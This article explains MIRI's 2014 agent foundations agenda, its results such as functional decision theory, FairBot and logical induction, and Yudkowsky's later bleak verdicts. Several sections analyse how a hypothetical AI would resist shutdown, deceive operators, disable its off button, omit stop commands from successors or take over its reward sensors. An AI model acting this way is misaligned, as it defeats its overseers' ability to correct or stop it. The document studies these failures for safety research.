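# MIRI's 2014 agent foundations agenda and Yudkowsky's later verdict on it

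## The 2014 agenda: its argument and its list of problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than people. In December 2014 it released *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which set out a programme of mathematical research meant to make it possible to build such a system safely. The programme, later named "agent foundations", concerns what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals well while being part of the world it acts on. In 2021 and 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that work on alignment, including MIRI's, had not produced what was needed.

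Few people worked on the subject in 2014. MIRI began the year with several open problems and very few people to work on them, according to its *2014 review* (2015). It raised about $1.24 million in donations that year, and by March 2015 it had grown from one full-time technical researcher to four. Soares and Fallenstein joined in April 2014. Fallenstein had attended four MIRI workshops and contributed to several results, according to MIRI's announcement of the two hires (2014). Soares recalled in *Introductions* (2015) that he was still working at Google when he attended his first workshop in December 2013. Outside MIRI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern about AI in the press. MIRI compiled the agenda for a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

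### Three challenges

The agenda calls a system superintelligent if it is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase borrowed from Bostrom. Soares and Fallenstein expected such a system to cause trouble even if nobody gave it a malicious goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default the system has an incentive to take resources that people are using. Because people would object, it also has an incentive to deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it.

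They drew three challenges from this. Designers need an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it. They also need the agent to tolerate their errors by cooperating while they repair the first version, which will certainly contain mistakes. Finally, designers need to specify beneficial goals precisely enough for a machine. The agenda uses "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

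The first challenge, highly reliable agent design, takes up four of the agenda's six research topics because it offered the most questions a mathematician could start on immediately. Soares and Fallenstein did not rank it above the other two challenges.

### Why theory first

Soares and Fallenstein began their case against relying on tests with an experiment from Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that searches for designs by varying and selecting candidates, to make an oscillator. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found that design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, so no amount of testing in simulation would have revealed the possibility.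 Soares and Fallenstein expected a search process smarter than its programmers to find much stranger shortcuts, with far more at stake.

The circuit supports half of the argument, that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to the world. Soares and Fallenstein used chess to support the other half, that theory would supply the missing confidence. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess, because its moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of each possible game, then work backwards from the finished games to find the best move now. No computer can complete this calculation, but the tree of moves shows what a practical shortcut should approximate, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it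 would be quite difficult to justify confidence in any chess heuristic without it. They wanted a comparable theory of general intelligence.

In the agenda, a formal understanding of a system means knowing precisely what problem it is meant to solve and precisely why this particular system should solve it. The agenda is about the first part, since the second has to wait for real smarter-than-human systems.

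The chess analogy makes the plan look slightly better than it was. Shannon started from a complete set of rules, but nobody has an equivalent for an agent acting in the physical world, and writing one down was much of what the agenda proposed to do. Even in chess, practice followed theory slowly. MIRI (2015), restating the case the following summer, counted forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein also conceded that application has come before theory in many fields, but they claimed that it must not do so where mistakes can kill people.

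MIRI's restatement also gave its rule for finding problems, which was to ask what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. With unlimited computing power, for example, researchers already know how to solve computer vision. They could build a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, then search all programs up to some size for those that predict the scores, and give the answers those programs predict will score highest. The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the highest-scoring plan is very likely to be breaking it open and altering it. But nobody could have written a program that fills the universe with diamond, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI took this as a sign that whole concepts were missing, as they had been for Poe. It acknowledged that the controversial step was going from such puzzles to theory that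 would help with real systems of any architecture.

### What got onto the list

Soares and Fallenstein included only problems that met four conditions. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered absolutely crucial, because an active community was already working on it. It had to be relevant to aligned systems in particular. Finally, it had to be work that people could not safely delegate to machines. Computer vision does not meet this last condition, because most intelligent agents would have their own reasons to improve their vision. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown by one's operators without resisting or manipulating them, clearly meets it, because an agent with an incentive to manipulate people could not be trusted to develop a theory of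 how to avoid doing so.

The final list meets the condition about alignment least well. Decision theory and the theory of reasoning under uncertainty sound like general AI research, and Soares and Fallenstein reported that some readers thought so. They agreed that progress could help people build intelligent systems of every kind. But they argued that heuristics nobody understands might be enough to produce a superintelligence and were unlikely to produce an aligned one, so the theory would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, while other systems could be built without it. Apart from the chess analogy, they gave little to show how much more the theory would help with aligned systems than with others.

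The agenda labels fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one.

| Topic | Problem | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains and computes the agent itself? |
| | Ontology identification | How can an agent find the things its goals refer to inside its model of the world? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always identifies the best action available to a given agent? |
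| | Logical counterfactuals | What else would be true if a fixed algorithm gave a different output? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic? |
| | Logical priors | What probabilities should it start from? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter one? |
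| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons as it does, without paradox? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects the fact that the agent may itself be dangerously flawed? |
| | Utility indifference | Can preferences switch on demand without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch? |
| | Domesticity | How can designers safely give an agent an incentive to have little impact? |
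| Value learning | Multi-level world models | How can an agent build layered models from sense data, so that its goals can attach to them? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can a system detect what its training data leave open? |
| | Operator modelling | How can a system model its operators well enough to extract their preferences? |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What ought one to do when unsure what one ought to do? |

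The decision theory problems arise because the obvious way to choose an action, working out what would happen under each one and taking the best, is not fully defined. A deterministic program will take only one action, so "what would happen" under the others needs a definition. Suppose the program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, although the copy is bound to make the same move. Treating the two moves as linked seems right here, but it is less clear what to do if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the program only 98% of the time. An answer requires logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would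 follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known facts when working it out takes too much computation. A person can know exactly how a Rube Goldberg machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. MIRI's later work on logical induction addresses this problem.

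Vingean reflection means reasoning reliably about an agent smarter than oneself without predicting each of its actions. A system that designs its own successor has to do this, because if it could compute the successor's every move, the successor would not be smarter. A reasoner that relies on formal proof, which seems the natural tool for such a high-stakes judgement, cannot in general prove that a successor using the same proof system is sound. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle.

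On error tolerance, the agenda rejects simply penalising deception, because the agent would still have an incentive to deceive and would look for deceptions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Researchers were instead working on a toy problem called the shutdown problem, which is to give an agent preferences under which it shuts down when someone presses a button, but neither causes nor prevents the press.

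Value learning is the problem of getting a system to acquire its operators' values. Understanding those values is not enough, because a system can understand a goal without having it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. The system would presumably learn the values from examples, which can mislead it. If the training data label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be a preference for human-shaped things that mimic happiness, which simple animatronic figures would satisfy.

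### Naturalized induction

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explained this problem by starting from a version that Ray Solomonoff had solved, in theory, half a century earlier. Solomonoff's agent sits outside its environment. Each turn the environment emits one bit, and the agent states in advance the probability that the bit will be a 1. The environment can be any computer program M. If Mₜ is the bit at turn t and Aₜ the agent's probability for a 1, the agent's score against M is

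S(A, M) = Σₜ [ Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ) ]

which is zero for perfect foresight and falls as the agent puts confidence in wrong bits. To get an overall score, Solomonoff's problem adds up the results across all programs and gives simple ones more weight: a program that takes n bits to specify counts for 2⁻ⁿ.

The ideal solution is to start with every program, weighted in this way, discard the programs that get an observation wrong, and predict the next bit according to the weights of those that remain. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge on the true probabilities for any computable source. No real machine can run the procedure, but it gave computer science some lasting tools, including a precise measure of complexity.

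A real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, which makes each part of the construction hard to define. Almost no programs contain the agent, so it is unclear which programs should count as possible worlds, or what it means for a program to "contain" an algorithm. The set of possible worlds has to include the actual universe, whose physics may surprise everybody. It is also unclear whether an agent should earn credit for building a new sensor, or for changing its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and what simplicity means for a whole possible reality.

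Solomonoff's ideal predictor also has to be bigger than its environment, since it holds every program and one of them is the true one. If a designer limits it to programs that take at most t steps per turn, checking them all takes the predictor itself more than t steps. The world it lives in must then also run for more than t steps per turn, so that world is not among its hypotheses. Soares observed that such a predictor would give zero probability to its own existence. An agent inside the world has to reason about something too large for it to compute, which is why the agenda treats logical uncertainty as a prerequisite.

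Adding actions doesn't close the gap. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's problem to agents that act on the environment and collect rewards from it; AIXI is his idealised solution. Soares described a game that Hutter's framework cannot represent. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box and take ten. Cracking it requires heavy computation, and if the box's thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, all the prizes are destroyed. The result depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. In Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the agent's outputs, so the heat cannot affect the box.

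### Ontology identification

AIXI's second limitation is that its reward arrives through its senses, so its best plan may be to take control of them. If the reward depends on smiling faces in a video feed, a capable agent can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep anyone from removing it. Designers want the agent's goals to be about the world itself. The agenda's test case leaves out every ethical difficulty. The goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

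Even that goal has no clear definition in terms of AIXI's hypotheses, which are arbitrary programs that happen to predict its observations. One of them may contain a perfect simulation of every atom in the solar system, but there is no general rule for identifying which parts of an unknown program represent carbon.

Suppose the designers build in the right vocabulary, so that every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms and the agent can count the carbon. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, works through what happens when this agent meets evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, but the agent has no hypothesis of that kind. The simplest explanation it can form is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of atoms, which simulates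 quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It then acts to increase the diamond in that imaginary outer universe. In effect, it cares only about diamond made from indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist in our world.

Today's designers know about quantum mechanics, but they can't be sure it is the deepest level of physics. A bounded agent would meet the same difficulty much earlier, whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamond. Asking the programmers for help may only move the problem, since the agent then has to find "programmers" in a world model that no longer has people as basic parts. There are also borderline cases that no formula settles, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts. The article reports no candidate formula for carrying a goal from one world model to another. If there is none even for diamond, it is hard to see how anyone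 could do this for human welfare.

### What the agenda promised, and its second edition

Soares and Fallenstein promised rather little. They said repeatedly that research now would make it "easier" to design aligned systems later. They did not claim that solving the fourteen problems would yield an aligned system, and they expected significant further effort once there were real designs to work on. They also did not expect anyone to run the idealised solutions. Soares thought that answers to naturalized induction would be impractical at best and almost certainly uncomputable, but he hoped for concepts for judging practical programs. Their one bold claim was that, without such theory, systems built from poorly understood heuristics were unlikely to be alignable.

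Under the heading "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" they replied that any work done in advance might prove irrelevant, and that the alternative was to try to come up with all the relevant theory at the last minute. This reply compares starting early with waiting, but not this research with other alignment work the same few people could have done. The closing call to arms does ask for significant effort on alignment, whether or not it follows their path.

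To the question "Why Start Now?", the 2014 agenda answered that reluctance to start seemed to come from a fear of wasted effort. It also warned that people would feel "chagrin" if the theory of corrigibility, which it acknowledged was immature, had got no further some decades later, just when designers were about to need it.

That warning is missing from the revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which Springer published in 2017 in an anthology on the technological singularity. Soares and Fallenstein kept all fifteen problems and most of the wording. They moved the selection criteria to the front, renamed the section on value learning "Value Specification", and folded the reply about irrelevance into "Why Start Now?", adding that a failure to prepare carried substantially larger risks. They also softened several claims. "Drastically easier"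 became "markedly easier", and they replaced the claim that it was crucial for the theory to come first with a call for "certain theoretical insights". They now wrote that progress on the problems seemed possible in the near future, though it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved".

The new title was meant to help distinguish this agenda from a second one that MIRI was about to pursue in parallel, according to a note MIRI added in July 2016 to its December 2014 release post, *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Jessica Taylor led the second agenda, which concerned machine learning, as MIRI (2016) told its supporters that August. MIRI would spend about half its time on each, according to its *New paper* (2016).

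## The results and the gaps they left, 2014 to 2020

MIRI's first notable result on these problems came before the agenda. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, a group that included Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code.

### Programs that can read each other

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a two-player game to show numerically how causal reasoning fails against an identical copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the reasoner treats the copy's chance of cooperating as a fixed p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

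If the programs can read each other's code, there is a simple solution, which game theorists had described by 1988. Each program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. But Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding one irrelevant comment to one copy would end the cooperation. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, since each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

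*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used proofs instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard axiom system for the whole numbers. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

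It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, determines which one occurs. The theorem is that if a system proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof in this system", then it proves φ.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

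1. By the way the programs work, □A → B and □B → A. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Chaining the two gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had found this result earlier, in an unpublished draft. The result holds even if the two FairBots use different programming languages and, in many cases, different axioms. A program that checks only proofs up to a large enough length behaves the same way. Critch also proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

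FairBot's obvious fault is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

Barasz and colleagues could not show that PrudentBot was the best program of its kind, or even find a useful definition of "best". For any two such programs that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. The setting also depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. They claimed only to have shown that this kind of cooperation was possible, and said that whether it was practical was a separate question. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025)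 still uses two FairBots as its worked example of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

A larger gap for the agenda is that FairBot never compares its own options. It follows a rule that its designers chose, which leaves open how an agent should work out which rule or action is best.

### Functional decision theory

The obvious next step was to have the agent search for proofs about its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein described a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof of "if the program takes this action, this outcome follows", and recommends the first action for which it finds one.

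The procedure can go wrong because anything follows from a false statement. Take a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never outputs Medium, "if it outputs Medium, it earns 3" is a theorem, and the procedure may pick Medium as the best choice. This failure goes away when the procedure evaluates itself, because it would then take an action it had proved it would not take, which is a contradiction. But the procedure still needs an impossible computer that can tell whether a proof exists, and it doesn't work when outcomes depend on chance.

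Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) instead proposed, in *Functional Decision Theory*, that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. The contrast with causal decision theory is clearest in the formulas. Both theories start from a model of the world with arrows showing what depends on what. The "do" operation sets one variable and updates only what lies downstream of it.

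Causal: choose the a that maximises E[ V | do(Act = a) ]

Functional: choose the a that maximises E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

Here V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G the diagram of arrows, and x what the agent has observed. The causal agent changes its own physical act but not its twin's. The functional agent changes the output of the function that both twins compute, which changes both acts, so the agent cooperates.

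The same rule gives attractive answers where older theories disagree. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a clear box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Causal reasoners take both boxes and usually find the opaque one empty. Evidential reasoners, who choose the act that would be the best news, take one box and usually get the $1 million. But they also give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and only shares a common cause, such as a gene, with cancer. The functional agent takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on its decision function. It also smokes, because its decision function doesn't affect whether it gets cancer.

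The theory has no method for drawing the arrows in its diagram of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would take any logical statement and return the world as it would be if that statement were true. They wrote that it was not clear how to define one, so they required the diagram as an input. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had explained how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody had done this for logical ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares called finding a method perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. This is more or less the agenda's problem of logical counterfactuals. Anybody can draw the diagram by hand for an exact twin, but for the looser matches that the agenda had asked about, the theory gives no answer until somebody supplies the arrows.

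### Logical induction

Researchers made more progress on the agenda's problem of logical uncertainty, which is what probabilities a limited reasoner should give to mathematical statements it can't yet prove or refute. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an appealing set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed that no computer could even approximate it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found a method that a computer can run, at least in principle.

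"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. A slow theorem prover releases proofs one after another. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with bounded losses can make unbounded profits against it. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

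The digits of pi illustrate why this works. Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for every large n. A trader can sell one share for each digit, collecting 50 cents each time and paying out 10 cents on average, because about one digit in ten is a 7. The profits grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. Prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless a trader could use some quick way to predict the digits, in which case the prices would have to reflect it. The reasoner gets these probabilities right long before it could calculate the digits.

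Many other good properties follow from the same criterion. The reasoner's beliefs are logically consistent in the limit. It also learns what its own current probabilities are, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion whatever trusted theory the theorem prover uses.

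This is probably the most complete answer MIRI gave to any problem on its list, but it was still partial. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they give little help to an engineer who wants to know how far to trust a system's reasoning now. The algorithm also wastes computing power and doesn't choose what to reason about next. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

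Logical induction also did not supply the missing piece of decision theory, a definition of probability conditional on a false logical statement, such as "this program cooperates" when in fact it defects. Yudkowsky and Soares still had no such definition a year later. A logical inductor correctly learns that such statements are false, but a decision theory requires a way to work out what would follow if they were true.

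### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, creates a problem for an agent building a better version of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding plans, so the agent can't list in advance what the successor will do.

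1. The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. In symbols, it knows □Safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that b really is safe. So T must prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that the successor might take.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

If T proved, for every action, that a proof of safety in T implies the action is safe, then T would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. So the agent can trust its successor only on actions the agent could have approved itself, one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

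Löb's theorem does allow the agent to use a stronger system than its successor, with an added axiom that the successor's system is sound. But the successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker system. Some reasoning power is lost at each step, which an agent that hopes to improve itself many times would prefer to avoid.

Dropping the demand for proof creates a different problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed in *Embedded Agency* (2019, first posted online in 2018). They noted that an agent which trusts its future self without good reason may put off a task forever, because each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will do it. *Embedded Agency* restates the agenda's problems as consequences of a single fact, that an agent is part of the world it is trying to understand and change.

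Probabilities help somewhat. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within an arbitrarily small error. But Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the obstacles carried over from formal logic to early probabilistic systems. The self-trust of logical inductors was a better result, but it is a long-run property of a reasoner that takes no actions, and an agent about to rewrite its own code needs assurance about that rewrite. When *Embedded Agency* was written, the results on agents trusting their successors covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that accept any option above a set threshold.

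The obstacle also arises outside MIRI's models. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent for the same reason once the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two weaker logics as a remedy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of self-improving AI, replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period. Engineers may well handle the problem this way in practice, but it falls some way short of the agenda's goal of very high confidence.

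Work on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, produced less. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. When a definite answer would create a paradox, the oracle answers at random. Reflective oracles let equally powerful agents reason about one another without infinite regress, but no ordinary computer can implement one exactly.

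### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed the shutdown problem in detail. They did not expect anyone to fit a real superintelligence with a shutdown button. They wanted the smallest problem in which the difficulties of correction appear. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They set five requirements:

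- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds successors and subsystems only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not ensure that it will accept correction. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

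Another simple idea is to reward the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the reward is 10 for the task and 1 for shutdown, and the chance of a press is 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it can disable the button and doing so reduces its reward by only 0.1, it can get 9.9, so it will disable the button. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 reverses the problem, because the agent would then gain by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful.

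The two rewards have to balance, and they have to stay balanced as the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a way to do this, called utility indifference. According to the LessWrong article *utility indifference*, it was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a correction after a press:

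correction = (expected task value if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown value if somebody presses)

In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is now worth 1 + 9 = 10. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9.9, so the agent leaves it alone. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down.

But the agent now doesn't care what happens after a press, so it fails the requirement about successors. If it were writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery stop on command reduced the plan's value from 10 to 9.9, it would leave out the stop command. It would do this however dangerous the machinery was, because the correction makes up for any loss after a press. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any value, however little, to keep its subsystems under control.

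The agent also fails the requirements about causing and preventing a press. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent values the plan at 10. It behaves as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle a device that pressed the button after good news.

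Soares and colleagues thought that a better account of counterfactuals might fix this second failure, which ties it to the gap in decision theory. The failure over successors seemed worse to them because the balancing itself causes it. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary task-maximiser until the button is pressed has no reason to use any resources to keep itself stoppable. Armstrong's version avoids the problem with successors but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

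Even a perfect formula would not define "shut down" for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might hurt people nearby, and dismantling the site safely might keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide open" and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Researchers were still proposing new approaches after 2022.

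### Machine learning, then engineering

Taylor's talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, set out three assumptions behind MIRI's second agenda, which was on machine learning. They were that advanced AI would probably look like a more powerful version of existing machine learning, that it might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it would be a good idea to build systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer, before trying anything more ambitious. She wasn't confident in all three but thought them likely enough to deserve attention. The 2014 problems, by contrast, were meant to apply to any design.

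*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed eight topics. Several came directly from the older agenda's sections on error tolerance and value learning. One topic was how to make a classifier detect ambiguities in its training data. The paper retold a parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Ideally, the network would have requested clarification about how to classify a Soviet tank under cloud.

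A method with guarantees already existed for simple cases. The learner keeps several models that fit the data, answers when they agree, and asks a person when they don't. This works if one of the models is exactly right. Taylor pointed out that none of a real system's models will be exactly right, because the universe is too big to fit among its hypotheses. So the practical agenda faced much the same difficulty as naturalized induction.

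Another topic was mild optimisation, or getting a system to stop once it has done a task well enough. Taylor's proposal, quantilization, has the system choose at random from, say, the top 1% of the actions a trusted source such as a person might take. Any particular disaster is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the source acted alone.

Neither agenda remained MIRI's main focus for long. From 2017 to 2020, according to its later account of its strategy, MIRI put most of its effort into new research directions that involved much more engineering. It announced in 2018 that it would keep most of this work private by default, so outsiders had little to judge the work by.

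In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His verdict did not cover the 2014 agenda. MIRI was regrouping and looking for other plans. It continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, with a team that stayed the same size and that it did not try to expand.

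## Yudkowsky's statements of 2021 and 2022

Soares's admission of December 2020 concerned one line of research at one organisation. Between September 2021 and June 2022, Yudkowsky gave a much broader verdict in a group chat, a series of recorded debates and two long posts. Most of it was about other people's work or humanity's chances, and only a few sentences were about MIRI.

### What he said, and about whom

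In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat whose other participants were anonymous by default. One of them asked what he would have researchers work on if he could direct them all. "I don't know," he replied. He didn't see a way out "through hard work alone", and he wondered what other people were supposed to do about alignment "when I'm not sure what to try there myself". He had what he called a few stupid ideas to test in machine learning, but they required a fairly large private project staffed by people he trusted, and he wasn't sure how to set one up.

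His view of the safety community as a whole was "very grim". He thought almost everybody was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would be useless for a superintelligent system. He argued that researchers like projects they know will succeed and end in a paper, which rules out real research from the start. But he made some exceptions. In his view, Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, and although they were all wrong, ten more people like him might get somewhere. He thought Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". He credited Armstrong with good work on formalising the shutdown problem, and people at MIRI, past and present, with "some actually-useful notions here and there", such as Taylor's quantilization.

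This is faint praise for an organisation he co-founded, though he did exclude MIRI's work from the "vast desert" where he placed nearly everything else. Neither the shutdown problem nor quantilization belongs to the logic and decision theory that made up most of the 2014 agenda.

One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. He expected people to write many papers on small problems and still end up facing a dangerous model that nobody could interpret.

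MIRI released the chat in November, shortly before a series of longer debates that Rob Bensinger edited and posted as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. In the first debate, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, MIRI's theoretical work comes up mainly as a teaching example. Yudkowsky said the only way to make somebody see why corrigibility is unnatural might be to have them try to design an agent that lets people press a shutdown button, and show them how each attempt fails. He also corrected Ngo's summaries of his views. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky said this amounted to lying down and dying, and wanted "not presently on course to be good enough" instead.

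On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with slightly more dignity". The post measures dignity by humanity's odds of survival, so a project earns dignity by improving those odds, however bad they are. The date caused some confusion, and a colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk.

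In the post, Yudkowsky gives his plainest judgement of his own organisation: "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't." AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points about why AGI would kill everyone on the current course. Three of them are about the state of research, and each has a different target:

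- Point 23 is about MIRI and a single problem. He wrote that MIRI had "tried and failed" to work out a coherent formula for an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't try to cause it.
- Point 38 is about the field of AI safety, which he said was "not making real progress" and could not recognise progress if it happened. A billion dollars would buy mostly noise.
- Point 42 is about everyone. "There's no plan," he wrote, and he could see gaping holes in every candidate.

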